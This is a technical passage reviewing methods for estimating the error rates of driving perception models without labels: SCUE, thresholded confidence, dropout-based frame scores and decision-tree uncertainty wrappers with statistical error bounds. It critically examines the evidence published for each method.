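Farhad and colleagues tested SCUE on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, with a 12-layer network that was 99.6% accurate on clean validation images. They corrupted a random half of the test images, adding artificial fog to three quarters of that half and frost to three quarters, so some images had both. Accuracy across all the test images, clean and corrupted, fell to about 64%.

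They fitted the curves on this fog-and-frost mixture and evaluated them on separate images in windows of 50. One evaluation set had the same corruptions, one had frost and snow, and one had motion blur and defocus blur, neither of which appeared in the calibration data. The monitor rejected a window if its expected error rate was above 0.5. Each cell gives the windows the monitor rejected, those it rejected although their true error rate was below 0.5, and those it did not reject although their true error rate was above 0.5.

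| Distance | Fog and frost | Frost and snow | Two kinds of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér–von Mises | 9 / 3 / 2 | 12 / 6 / 2 | 15 / 7 / 0 |
| Anderson-Darling | 10 / 4 / 2 | 16 / 10 / 2 | 15 / 7 / 0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 11 / 0 / 1 | 14 / 7 / 3 | 13 / 5 / 0 |
| Wasserstein | 14 / 7 / 2 | 20 / 13 / 1 | 16 / 8 / 0 |
| DTS (a weighted Wasserstein distance) | 17 / 9 / 1 | 19 / 14 / 3 | 23 / 17 / 1 |
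| Epps-Singleton | 11 / 4 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 4 | 16 / 9 / 0 |

Kolmogorov-Smirnov did best on the familiar corruptions, fog and frost, with no false rejections and one miss. Every distance falsely rejected more windows on each of the other two sets. Misses did not increase in the same way, and five of the six distances had none on the blurred images. The curves were too cautious for these corruptions, which reduces availability more than safety.

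The counts are too small to support much more. The number of truly bad windows (rejected minus falsely rejected plus missed) depends only on the images, so it should be the same for every distance within a column. In the fog-and-frost column it is 8 for three distances, 9 for two and 12 for Kolmogorov-Smirnov. It ranges from 8 to 10 in one of the other columns and from 7 to 8 in the other. Kolmogorov-Smirnov's apparent lead on the familiar corruptions therefore comes from the row least consistent with the others. With about 8 bad windows in a set, a monitor that misses 30% of them in the long run would catch all 8 about 6% of the time, or more often if the windows overlap.

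Farhad and colleagues say that they chose the 0.5 cut-off arbitrarily. It is far too lenient for a car, since a sign reader that is wrong 45% of the time would pass. The test doesn't show whether SCUE can distinguish a 2% error rate from a 6% one, which a developer would want to know.

### Against the fixed thresholds

A second comparison was between SCUE and SafeML's fixed thresholds on the fog-and-frost images. A window counted as bad if its error rate was above 0.4. Farhad and colleagues had derived the original thresholds in the 2022 paper by leaving out a class, so the 2023 paper also included thresholds refitted for this task.

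| Distance | SCUE above 0.4 | 2022 thresholds | Refitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér–von Mises | 125 / 16 / 23 | 0 / 0 / 104 | 3 / 1 / 103 |
| Anderson-Darling | 133 / 19 / 21 | 61 / 53 / 102 | 7 / 5 / 103 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 139 / 16 / 15 | 89 / 72 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 104 |
| Wasserstein | 129 / 20 / 27 | 517 / 353 / 0 | 71 / 61 / 100 |
| DTS | 137 / 27 / 29 | – | 42 / 37 / 102 |
| Epps-Singleton | 154 / 35 / 23 | – | – |

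SCUE missed between 11% and 21% of the bad windows. The original Wasserstein threshold caught them all but produced 353 false rejections, and the other fixed thresholds missed nearly every bad window. Farhad and colleagues conclude that SCUE addresses most of the older method's problems.

The implied counts of bad windows are inconsistent here too, and by more than before. The SCUE column implies 132 to 142 bad windows, the 2022 thresholds 104 to 164, and the refitted thresholds 104 to 110, although all three supposedly come from the same images.

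Because SCUE's curve rises with distance, rejecting windows where the curve exceeds 0.4 is the same as rejecting those beyond a fixed distance. In the invented example above, the curve reaches 0.4 at a distance of 0.3, so a distance threshold of 0.3 would make the same decisions. A well-placed threshold on the raw distance could therefore have matched SCUE's results in this table. The table is evidence that fitting a curve to labelled batches is a good way to place the threshold, but it can't show a benefit from the score being continuous. That benefit would have to come from using the error rate itself or from changing the cut-off while driving.

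The two tables together also show how little the evaluation windows varied. If windows of 50 images are drawn at random from a set that the network classifies with 64% accuracy, about 1.5% of them will have an error rate above 0.5, and about 23% will have one above 0.4. Assuming 600 windows (the paper doesn't give the total, but one threshold rejected 517), that makes about 9 and 137, close to the roughly 8 and 135 in the tables. So the windows probably differed mostly by chance, with error rates clustered around 36%. The evaluation barely tested most of the curve, including the low error rates at which a car should operate nearly all the time. Farhad and colleagues mention the limited range of accuracies as a reason for the weak results of Epps-Singleton.

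### What the calibration batches leave out

SCUE's batches have evenly spread error rates so that the curve has data along its whole length. Real driving has a very different mix, which biases the estimate whenever the distance predicts the error rate imperfectly. Suppose a distance of 0.2 occurs in 10% of windows with a 5% error rate and in 40% of windows with a 50% error rate. If the calibration set contains equal numbers of both, the average error rate at that distance is 41%. On a road where 99% of windows have the lower error rate, it is 6.7%, but the curve would still return 41% and the car would slow down unnecessarily. In a long stretch of bad weather, when windows with high error rates are more common than in the calibration set, the curve would underestimate the error rate instead. The developer could weight the calibration batches by how often their error rates occur on the road,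 but the right weights would change with the weather.

The calibration batches also have the wrong mix of images. In step 2, a batch with a 50% error rate combines correct predictions, mostly on clean images, with wrong predictions on corrupted ones, but real fog affects every frame at once. If the network kept its accuracy of nearly 100% on the clean half of the traffic-sign images, it must have got about 28% of the corrupted half right. A window of only corrupted images would then have a 72% error rate, but its distance would be close to that of calibration batches with an error rate near 100%, because only those batches consist almost entirely of corrupted images. SCUE would therefore overstate the error rate by more than 25 percentage points, unless the images that the network still recognises are also closer to the training data in the features that SafeML compares.

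This is harder to sort out because the paper describes the two groups as images inside and outside the operational design domain, but its algorithm labels $i/m$ the ratio of correct samples and stores it as the accuracy. These are different quantities if the network gets some corrupted images right.

More fundamentally, SCUE scores a window rather than each prediction. If the estimate is 0.1 for 50 frames, every frame gets the same 0.1, whether the five expected errors are spread out or all fall in the half second when a pedestrian steps into the road. Farhad and colleagues add that developers have to adapt the method for object recognition and segmentation, which lack a clear right-or-wrong answer for each image. They also note that when recordings are in time order, a sliding window may never produce batches across the full range of error rates.

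*Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, a demonstration by Fraunhofer IESE, extended the method to detecting people. Several of the SCUE researchers work at this German institute. The demonstration also repeated the traffic-sign example with another network and 1,500 calibration batches. The estimates were 0 to 0.11 for ten batches of traffic signs and 0.88 to 1 for ten batches of house numbers from street photographs. For a person detector trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, the estimates were 0.01 to 0.15 on COCO and 0.43 to 0.47 on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.

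This separation is presented as a success, but the detector's actual error rate on Cityscapes is not reported. An estimate of 0.44 means that 44% of some kind of prediction will fail. If the true figure were 10%, SCUE would have recognised an unfamiliar dataset but greatly overestimated the error rate. The house numbers are a safer case, because a network trained only on traffic signs can't label them correctly.

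SCUE's curve is specific to one model. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) generalizes the idea with a learned evaluator, which estimates a model's performance from descriptors of the difference between the model's training data and its unlabelled new data. The evaluator can produce estimates even for models that were not used to train it.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another method uses the model's own confidence and needs no corrupted images. The simplest version takes the average confidence on the new data as the estimated accuracy. This works only if the confidence values are calibrated on the new data, but the previous section described networks whose average confidence on noisy images was 38 points too high.

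Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which uses only the order of the confidence values and one reference point. On labelled data like the training set, the developer picks a threshold $t$ so that the share of inputs with confidence below $t$ equals the model's error rate:

$$\Pr{}_{\text{source}}\big(s(x)<t\big)=\Pr{}_{\text{source}}(\text{wrong}), \qquad \widehat{\text{error}}=\Pr{}_{\text{new}}\big(s(x)<t\big).$$

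The score $s$ can be the highest class probability (the confidence) or the negative entropy of the class probabilities. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 validation images wrong, and its three lowest confidences are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72. Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.72 puts two images below it, so 0.65 works. If 4 of the next 10 images have a confidence below 0.65, the estimated error rate is 40%. The two validation images below the threshold need not be the two the model got wrong, because only the totals have to match.

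Garg and colleagues measured the average gap between estimated and true accuracy after using validation data to rescale the confidences. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, the gap was 0.8 percentage points with the entropy score, compared with 6.0 for average confidence and 6.2 for a method that counts how often two networks disagree. On a naturally shifted version of CIFAR10, the gap was 2.9 points with the entropy score and 6.9 with average confidence.

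The results were much worse when the classes stayed the same but their members changed. In Living-17, one such test, a network learns broad classes of animals from some kinds of animal and is then tested on other kinds. The gap was 4.2 points when only the image style or quality changed and 11.4 points with new kinds of animal. It reached 18.3 points in a similar test with objects. For a car, a comparable change would be pedestrians wearing clothing that doesn't appear in the training data.

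Living-17 also provided direct evidence about curves like SCUE's. Garg and colleagues took a method that estimates error from the drop in average confidence and added a regression line, fitted to labelled data with corruptions and other shifts on the familiar kinds of animal. On new kinds of animal, the line reduced the average gap between estimated and actual error from 24.4 points to 13.3. Thresholded confidence, which used no labelled shifts, had a gap of 10.2. The relation between signal and error was different for the new shift than for the known ones. SCUE's curve depends on the same kind of relation, learned from fog and frost on traffic signs.

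A small mathematical model in the same paper shows when thresholded confidence works. In the model, a classifier relies partly on a feature that truly determines the label and partly on a shortcut that usually agrees with it. All the errors and low-confidence inputs lie in the group where the shortcut disagrees with the label. If that group grows from 10% to 30% of the data, the errors and the low-confidence inputs both triple, so the threshold still gives the exact error rate. But if the inputs within the group also change, for instance because the true feature now covers a narrower range, the two no longer rise in proportion and the method can overestimate accuracy. The method would suit fog that simply produces more of the hard frames already in the validation data, but not fog that hides people completely, so that the image looks like an empty road.

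### Newer versions

One threshold for all classes can fail for rare ones, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a separate threshold for each predicted class. Across two deliberately unbalanced versions of CIFAR and a set of skin-lesion photographs, this reduced the average gap for accuracy from 4.38 to 3.50 points. The paper's tool, MOVAL, also estimates measures other than accuracy and handles segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel.

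Recall was much harder to estimate than accuracy. Averaged over the modified methods, the gap for recall was 20.4 points with a common adjustment and 15.0 with separate ones. When the test images came only from the two rarest CIFAR classes, the gap for accuracy was still 21.7 points. The tests used everyday and medical images, so they don't cover driving, but missing a pedestrian is a recall error, and pedestrians may well be a rare class.

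*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model, CLIP, a general model trained on images with captions. The paper's method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's outputs to match the confidence level of the model under test, averages the two sets of predictions with more weight on the more confident model, and measures how well the tested model agrees with the average. It then applies a threshold as Garg and colleagues do. Over 18 test sets, FRAP's average gap was 6.53 points, compared with 8.45 for thresholded confidence and 6.72 for the best competitor, which uses optimal transport (a measure of how much one distribution must change to become another).

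Results varied widely around this average. FRAP was the most accurate method on only 6 of the 18 sets. On handwritten digits its gap was 12.4 points, while plain average confidence had a gap of 2.0. Replacing CLIP with random predictions raised the average gap only to 8.10, still lower than that of thresholded confidence, so part of the gain comes from something other than the information CLIP provides. Thresholded confidence had a gap of 12.0 points on naturally shifted CIFAR10 in these tests and 3.0 in those of Garg and colleagues. The newer tests included networks saved at different stages of training, which may explain the difference. The older figure could understate the gap for a particular network.

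Some evidence also comes from sensors other than cameras. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with an optimal-transport estimate that uses the class proportions of the training data as its reference. Most of the transport estimates stayed within 10 percentage points of the true error rate even as the mix of predicted classes moved away from the reference, while average confidence was more sensitive to that change. The fixed reference helps if the detector's predictions have drifted, but it may hurt if the real mix of objects has changed, as when a car passes a school at closing time.

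### A score for every frame

All of these methods estimate accuracy over a collection of inputs. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) instead gives a segmentation network a separate score for each camera frame. It uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times on the same image and randomly switches off some of its internal values each time. This method is related to the ensembles in the previous section but takes less compute, because it needs only one trained network.

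For each pixel, the monitor counts how many of the $n$ runs voted for each class. With $v_k$ for the votes of class $k$, and leaving out classes with no votes, the uncertainty of the pixel is

$$u = 1-\frac{\exp(\max_k v_k/n)}{\sum_{k}\exp(v_k/n)}.$$

With five runs, a unanimous vote gives 0, a 4–1 split gives 0.35 and a 3–2 split gives 0.45. If all five runs choose different classes, the score is 0.8, the maximum for five runs. The frame's score is the average over its pixels.

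Vogt and colleagues trained networks only on daytime or only on clear images from BDD10K, a driving dataset with pixel labels, and compared each frame's score with its true error rate. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings of the frames are identical. The correlation was about as strong outside the training conditions as inside them. It was 0.68 on daytime images and 0.74 on clear ones, the training conditions, compared with 0.77 at night, 0.68 at dawn, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. Because these are real changes in light and weather, the result is more relevant to a car than one from artificial frost on traffic signs.

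The rank correlation measures only how well the scores order the frames by error, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. For the same reason, a correlation below 1 does not show whether the method overestimates or underestimates errors, and the paper is wrong to infer from it that the method tends to underestimate them. To get a reliability score, the developer would still have to fit a curve from frame scores to errors on labelled frames, as SCUE does for distances. This would be easier than for SCUE, because each labelled frame supplies a score and an error, so the developer would not need to assemble artificial batches.

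Averaging over pixels also hides small objects. A pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 80 high covers about 0.3% of a 1280 by 720 image. If all those pixels went from a unanimous vote to a 3–2 split, the frame score would rise by about 0.001. If all the runs missed the pedestrian in the same way, the score would not rise at all.

Running the network five times per frame takes a lot of computation, so Vogt and colleagues also tried a rolling version with one run per frame and a vote across consecutive frames. But the car moves between frames, so disagreement in the vote can come from a change in the scene as well as a change in the network's answer. At 30 frames a second, the average score rose from 0.033 with three frames to 0.065 with nine. With nine frames at the lowest frame rate tested, it reached 0.118. Driving faster would have the same effect as lowering the frame rate, so a developer would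 need to correct the rolling score for speed before relating it to errors. The network's segmentation error stayed at 0.21 even when dropout switched off up to 40% of the values.

An earlier paper, *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), uses a measurement from outside the network to predict segmentation quality. One network estimates both the class of each pixel and its distance from the camera. The car can check the distance estimates against a laser scanner while driving, and a polynomial regression converts their quality into an expected segmentation quality. This could catch confident mistakes that the network repeats on every run, provided that whatever degrades the segmentation also degrades the distance estimates.

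### Why every method needs an assumption

No refinement can make these methods work for every shift, because unlabelled data do not determine the error rate. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be calculated only if the available information determines $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, for that data. Even perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs is not enough to determine it.

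A toy pedestrian detector shows the problem. It answers "pedestrian" whenever an image contains an upright shape. In the training data, 20% of images contain a pedestrian. The shape appears in 90% of those images and in 10% of the others, where it is a post. That puts an upright shape in 26% of all images. Now the car enters a street where 50% of images contain one, and nobody has labelled them. Covariate shift and label shift both fit this observation exactly:

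| | Images with an upright shape | Overall error rate | Images with a missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| New street, covariate shift | 50% | 16.7% | 1.4% |
| New street, label shift | 50% | 10% | 5% |

Under covariate shift, 31% of upright shapes are still posts, and the extra shapes cause more false alarms. Under label shift, the street has more pedestrians, so only 10% of the shapes are posts, but the detector still misses a tenth of the pedestrians. The overall error rate is lower under label shift, but the number of missed pedestrians is nearly four times as high. If $p(y\mid x)$ can change arbitrarily, the overall error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

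If the shift is known to be covariate shift, importance weighting can estimate the new error rate. It weights each labelled training example by $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, here 1.92 for images with an upright shape and 0.68 for the rest, and takes the weighted average of the errors. The result, 16.7%, is correct for the covariate shift but wrong for the label shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance-estimation methods commonly assume $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged, and that researchers have mostly studied such methods under strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

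The methods in this section rest on narrower assumptions, and a developer can test each one on labelled data from a given condition. SCUE requires that distance and error rise together on the road as they did in the calibration batches. Thresholded confidence requires that the share of low-confidence inputs keeps matching the share of errors. The dropout score requires that wrong pixel predictions are also unstable. Passing a test in rain does not prove that the assumption holds in snow, but it is better evidence than a curve fitted to artificial fog.

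Collecting more unlabelled driving data can't replace the labels. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that, for models that answer yes or no, estimating the error rate takes at least as many labelled examples as the VC dimension of the set of possible truths, however many unlabelled inputs are available. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs whose answers could come in every combination. This limit holds even when the data have not shifted. If two possible truths agree on all the labelled examples, training on those examples produces the same model under both, with the same output on every unlabelled input.

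## Error bounds that depend on weather, light and image quality

Since a developer needs labelled examples anyway, one option is to sort them by conditions that the car can measure, count the model's errors in each group, and calculate an upper bound on each group's error rate. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019), from Fraunhofer IESE, introduced the uncertainty wrapper, which is based on this idea. The wrapper treats the model as a black box, so it doesn't need the logits or internal features that most of the signals above require.

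### The parts of a wrapper

The wrapper separates three sources of error. Model fit covers mistakes the model makes even on good input, which ordinary testing measures. Input quality covers additional mistakes caused by rain, blur or a distant object. Scope compliance covers mistakes the model makes when used outside its intended scope.

The wrapper first turns sensor readings into factors that describe input quality. A rain sensor can measure the amount of rain, or a second network can detect rain in the image. A decision tree then sorts the frames into final groups, called leaves, using tests such as whether the rain is heavier than 2 mm an hour and whether the object is more than 15 metres away. Each leaf has its own error bound. For scope compliance, a separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the car is outside the intended scope, for instance from its GPS position.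 The wrapper then combines this probability with the leaf's bound.

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give the example of a network that reads a 50 km/h sign and produces the same output in three situations. The error bound is 0.2% in Mannheim without rain, 1.7% in Mannheim with 7 mm of rain an hour, and 100% in New York, which is outside the network's intended scope.

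The tree learns its questions from labelled frames. At each step, the usual algorithm picks the question that most reduces the Gini impurity, which is $2q(1-q)$ for a group with error rate $q$. In the earlier example with 2 errors in 100 clear frames and 20 in 100 foggy ones, the impurity is 0.1958 for all 200 frames and averages 0.1796 after a split by fog. The reduction of 0.0162 is twice the resolution of 0.0081 in the Brier table. Building the tree this way therefore favours groups that improve the score's resolution.

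The bounds have to come from data that wasn't used to build the tree. A tree that tries thousands of possible splits will find some groups that have few errors by luck, and their error rates would look too low on the same frames. The training and calibration data also need different mixes of weather. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper for German traffic signs with nine quality factors: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. They added each defect to the training images at low, medium and high intensity, so the tree had many examples of rare conditions. For the calibration images, they drew realistic combinations of defects from weather records and street locations, because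 a leaf's error rate still depends on the mix of frames in it.

The bounds were conservative but not very specific. The network misread 7.9% of the test images, and the basic wrapper, which processes one image at a time, explained only about a tenth of the variance in the network's errors. Unreliability was 0.0009, nearly all of it because the wrapper overestimated the error rate.

### From counted errors to a bound

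Suppose $k$ of the $n$ calibration frames in a leaf are errors. The exact upper bound $u$ is the error rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer would be just barely plausible:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.001 for 99.9% confidence. For a leaf without errors, only the first term remains, so

$$(1-u)^n=\alpha, \qquad u=1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration frames in each leaf. With 200 frames and no errors, the error bound is $u=1-0.001^{1/200}$, or about 3.4%. Lowering the bound to 0.72% requires $\ln 0.001/\ln(1-0.0072)$, or about 956, frames without an error.

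| Frames in the leaf | Errors | Observed error rate | Bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 956 | 0 | 0% | 0.72% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 1.9% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 1% | 1.2% |

The number of calibration frames limits how finely the tree can divide the conditions. If 10,000 frames are spread evenly over 50 leaves, no bound can be lower than 3.4%. With five leaves, a bound could be as low as 0.35%, but each leaf would mix more conditions.

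Groß and colleagues reached their lowest bound, 0.72%, with a version of the wrapper that also uses earlier frames. This bound applied to 65.9% of the test cases, so the leaf it came from probably held far more than 956 frames, including some errors.

An error bound differs from a reliability score. With 2 errors in 200 frames, the best estimate of the score is 0.99, while the bound allows an error rate of up to 5.5%. This gap comes from the small number of frames, not from the stakes, and it shrinks as the developer collects more data. Storing both numbers makes sense because the score can be checked for calibration and the bound shows how wrong the score might be.

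The 99.9% confidence also applies to each leaf separately. The tree of Groß and colleagues could be eight questions deep, which allows up to 256 leaves. With that many, the chance that at least one bound is too low could reach 23%. For 99.9% confidence in all the bounds at once, the developer would need a stricter level for each leaf, which would raise the bound for 200 error-free frames from 3.4% to 6.0%.

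A more serious problem is that the formula assumes independent frames. The traffic-sign calibration images show only 392 approaches to a sign, each rendered in 28 combinations of defects, and Groß and colleagues found that errors within one approach are strongly dependent. If a leaf holds 956 error-free images in groups of ten, and the predictions within a group are always all right or all wrong, the leaf has only about 96 independent cases, and the correct bound is 7.0% instead of 0.72%. For real images, the bound would fall between these two values.

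Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, used wrappers on networks that identify types of blood cell from laser measurements. They added up the bounds for individual cells to get a range for the share of each cell type in a blood sample. The ranges usually contained the true share, but some were too narrow. The researchers suggest that this may be because cells from the same sample are not independent, and note that collecting enough blood samples to avoid this dependence is nearly impossible. A car company can avoid it more easily by recording many separate drives and counting each encounter with a pedestrian once.

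Wrong labels also weaken the bound. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* considers a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, where the developer wants to show with 99.99% confidence that the network misses fewer than 0.2% of them. With perfect labels, the test allows just under 149 misses. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong and, in the worst case, each one hides a miss, the limit drops to just under 64. By the same reasoning, this label error rate would raise a leaf bound of 0.72% to 0.82%.

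### The chance of being outside the scope

The wrapper uses the inequality from the first section to combine the leaf bound $b$ with the probability $p$ of being outside the scope. The total error probability is therefore at most $b(1-p)+p$, or equivalently $1-(1-b)(1-p)$. (The stop-sign paper mistakenly simplifies this to $1-b(1-p)$.) The worst-case assumption behind the inequality goes back to the 2019 paper by Kläs and Sembach.

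With a leaf bound of 0.72% and $p$ at 1%, the total bound is 1.7%, and more than half of it comes from $p$. More calibration data can't bring the total below 1%, however good the model is. For the dry road in Mannheim, a total bound of 0.2% is possible only if $p$ is below 0.2%.

Before deployment, the developer estimates $p$ from expert judgement and records of where similar vehicles have driven. In the stop-sign example, the developer uses past vehicle locations, recorded images and the rate at which the authorities change the signs. The estimate grows with time since the last test, because new sign designs and new kinds of road user gradually make the test data obsolete. In this example the estimate is 0.05%, which takes up a quarter of the 0.2% target.

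The value of $p$ is the least reliable number in the calculation because it always depends partly on judgement about events that the developer may not have thought of. The leaf bound follows from counted errors at a stated level of confidence. An average over the fleet can also be badly wrong for one car. For example, a car kept in Kehl, just across the Rhine from Strasbourg, will leave Germany far more often than most.

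Checks during the drive can lower $p$ if the developer knows how often they work. Suppose that half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and that GPS detects 99% of those cases. Undetected out-of-scope use then falls from 0.05% to about 0.025%. There is no comparable figure for detectors of unfamiliar images, because the developer can measure their false alarms on familiar images but not what share of all possible unfamiliar images they catch. The stop-sign paper therefore recommends using monitors such as SafeML as a last line of defence but leaving them out of the calculation.

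SCUE estimates the share of wrong predictions in a window, not the probability of being outside the scope. It therefore doesn't solve this problem, even though Fraunhofer IESE describes it as a measure of scope compliance. Using it as $p$ in the formula could also count the effect of fog twice, since fog raises both the leaf bound and the distance from the training data.

### Softer boundaries

A decision tree gives the same bound to every frame in a leaf, so the bound can jump at a split. Suppose a tree splits at 15 metres, with a 5% error rate for closer pedestrians and 20% for those further away. When the distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, the estimate rises from 5% to 20%, although the image has hardly changed. Both figures can be correct averages for their groups, but small errors in the distance measurement could make the estimate switch back and forth, and the car might brake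 and accelerate in response.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tried several ways to smooth these jumps:

- A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Their splits fall in different places, so one large jump becomes several small ones.
- A fuzzy tree lets a frame belong partly to more than one branch. In one of their examples, a distance of 8.76 metres belongs half to one branch and half to the next, and the estimate is the weighted average of the leaves that the frame reaches.
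- A soft tree does the same with a smooth S-shaped curve at each split. If the curve in the example above has a steepness of 1 per metre, the estimates at 14.9 and 15.1 metres are 12.1% and 12.9%. A very steep curve would turn it back into an ordinary tree.

They also tested forests of fuzzy trees and of soft trees. They used YOLOv3, a detector trained on everyday photographs, to detect pedestrians up to 25 metres away in images from the CARLA simulator. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by its box and the true box was at least 25% of their combined area. They trained the trees on 1.2 million cases with evenly varied weather. Calibration and evaluation each used about 400,000 cases, with weather drawn from ten years of German records, and no simulated sequence appeared in both sets.

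In the results below, unexplained variance is the variance minus the resolution, and the last column shows the part of unreliability that comes from underestimating the error rate. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Brier score | Unexplained variance | Unreliability | From underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.1218 | 0.1211 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.1191 | 0.0065 | 0.1126 | 0.0592 |
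| Fuzzy tree | 0.1357 | 0.0125 | 0.1232 | 0.0762 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.1380 | 0.0041 | 0.1339 | 0.0861 |
| Soft tree | 0.1624 | 0.00001 | 0.1624 | 0.1066 |
| Soft forest | 0.1628 | 0.00001 | 0.1628 | 0.1075 |

The random forest had the best Brier score, about 2% lower than the single tree's. Gerber and colleagues still consider it less attractive in many cases, because its unreliability was much higher and much of that came from underestimating errors.

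That conclusion is doubtful, because the split of the Brier score into parts works badly for smooth scores. The split groups frames with the same stated probability. A tree gives all frames in a leaf the same value, while a smooth method can give almost every frame its own. If 100 frames contain 20 errors and all have a stated error probability of 0.20, the unexplained variance is 0.16 and the unreliability is 0. If the stated probabilities then change very slightly, so that no two are equal, each frame becomes its own group with an observed error rate of 0 or 1. The unexplained variance drops to 0 and the unreliability rises to 0.16, of which 0.128 counts as underestimation, although the forecast is practically the same.

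The results for the soft trees look like this. Taken literally, an unexplained variance of 0.00001 would mean that the groups separate YOLOv3's errors from its correct detections almost perfectly, which weather and distance could hardly do. The totals are still comparable, and they show that the fuzzy and soft methods did worse than the plain tree. To compare reliability, Gerber and colleagues would have had to sort the smooth scores into bands with many frames in each.

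The smooth methods have another disadvantage for a safety argument. A leaf bound applies to a group of frames that someone has counted, but an average of bounds from 100 different trees doesn't apply to any such group. The developer could restore a proper bound by sorting the forest's scores into bands and counting the errors in each band on fresh data, but the bound would then jump between bands.

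Smoothing also makes an estimate harder to explain and slower to compute. A tree of height 8 needs at most eight comparisons per frame, and an engineer can see the reason for the bound in a single path. A forest multiplies the number of comparisons and paths by the number of trees. In a fuzzy or soft tree, a frame can reach up to $2^8=256$ leaves, and all of them contribute to the result. Gerber and colleagues consider this manageable for small trees but a possible problem when computing time is limited. They also note that some jumps are real, and a developer can keep these by entering the factor as a category instead of a number.

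For a car, a plain tree with enough data in each leaf seems the better choice for computing the bound. The system that sets the speed can smooth its own response without changing what the bound means.

### Estimates from inside the model

The main alternative to the wrapper is for the model to estimate its own uncertainty, for example with a deep ensemble of separately trained networks. Gerber and colleagues report that a 2021 comparison by Jöckel and Kläs found the wrapper especially useful under imperfect conditions, such as limited training data. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the wrapper with a model's own uncertainty estimates and with conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The wrapper gave the most reliable error estimates for single predictions, a task that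 conformal prediction was not designed for. For prediction sets, combining the wrapper with conformal prediction worked best.

All of these comparisons come from Fraunhofer IESE, the institute that developed the wrapper. Its *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes practical experience from a project in which the institute and the automotive engineering company IAV applied the wrapper to an existing component. An independent test on real driving data would be more useful than another comparison by the institute.

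Newer work shows no clear winner among in-model methods. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) notes that deep ensembles usually do better than Monte Carlo dropout on unfamiliar data but require a lot of computation. netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection* found that neither was worth using with the detector YOLO11 under a change of domain. One minus the detector's ordinary confidence measured uncertainty better than either method and allowed a higher frame rate. This agrees with the results for softmax confidence on photographs, though the detector still gives no confidence score for pedestrians it misses.

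An ensemble can respond to anything visible in the image, including an odd pose or an unusual coat, but its members may all be confidently wrong in fog. A wrapper that measures fog will raise the error bound however confident the network is, but it gives every pedestrian in the same leaf the same bound. The two can be combined, because the model's output can itself serve as a quality factor. In the blood-cell study, adding the network's predicted class as a factor lowered the Brier score for lymphocytes from 0.00311 to 0.00286. For a car, the detector's confidence would be an obvious factor to add, and the tree would still get its error rates from counted cases.

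### Conditions that nobody measures

A leaf bound holds for the mix of frames in the calibration data, including any conditions that the tree doesn't take into account. Suppose a leaf covers dry daytime roads, and the lens is dirty in 5% of its frames. The model errs on 20% of the frames with a dirty lens and on 0.2% of the others, so the leaf's error rate is about 1.2%. If the car can't detect dirt on the lens, this figure is correct on average but far too low for a car whose lens is dirty today. In winter, when salt spray might leave half the lenses dirty, the average rises to 10.1%. The bound then fails for the fleet as a whole, even though the cars are on dry roads within the model's scope and every measured factor looks normal.

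A faulty measurement has a similar effect. If the rain sensor in the Mannheim example is stuck at zero, the wrapper reports a bound of 0.2% in heavy rain instead of 1.7%. Weather may also be hard to measure. For example, the camera-based estimators that Taylor and colleagues used failed to isolate fog.

Missed pedestrians are harder to handle because a real car has no distance measurement for someone it hasn't detected. The simulator recorded the distance of every pedestrian, including those YOLOv3 missed, and how much of each was hidden, so its results can make the wrapper look more specific than it would be on the road. The car can still use the tree for hypothetical pedestrians, for example by looking up how often the detector misses someone 20 metres away in the current rain. This gives a miss rate for each distance, but not the probability that someone is there.

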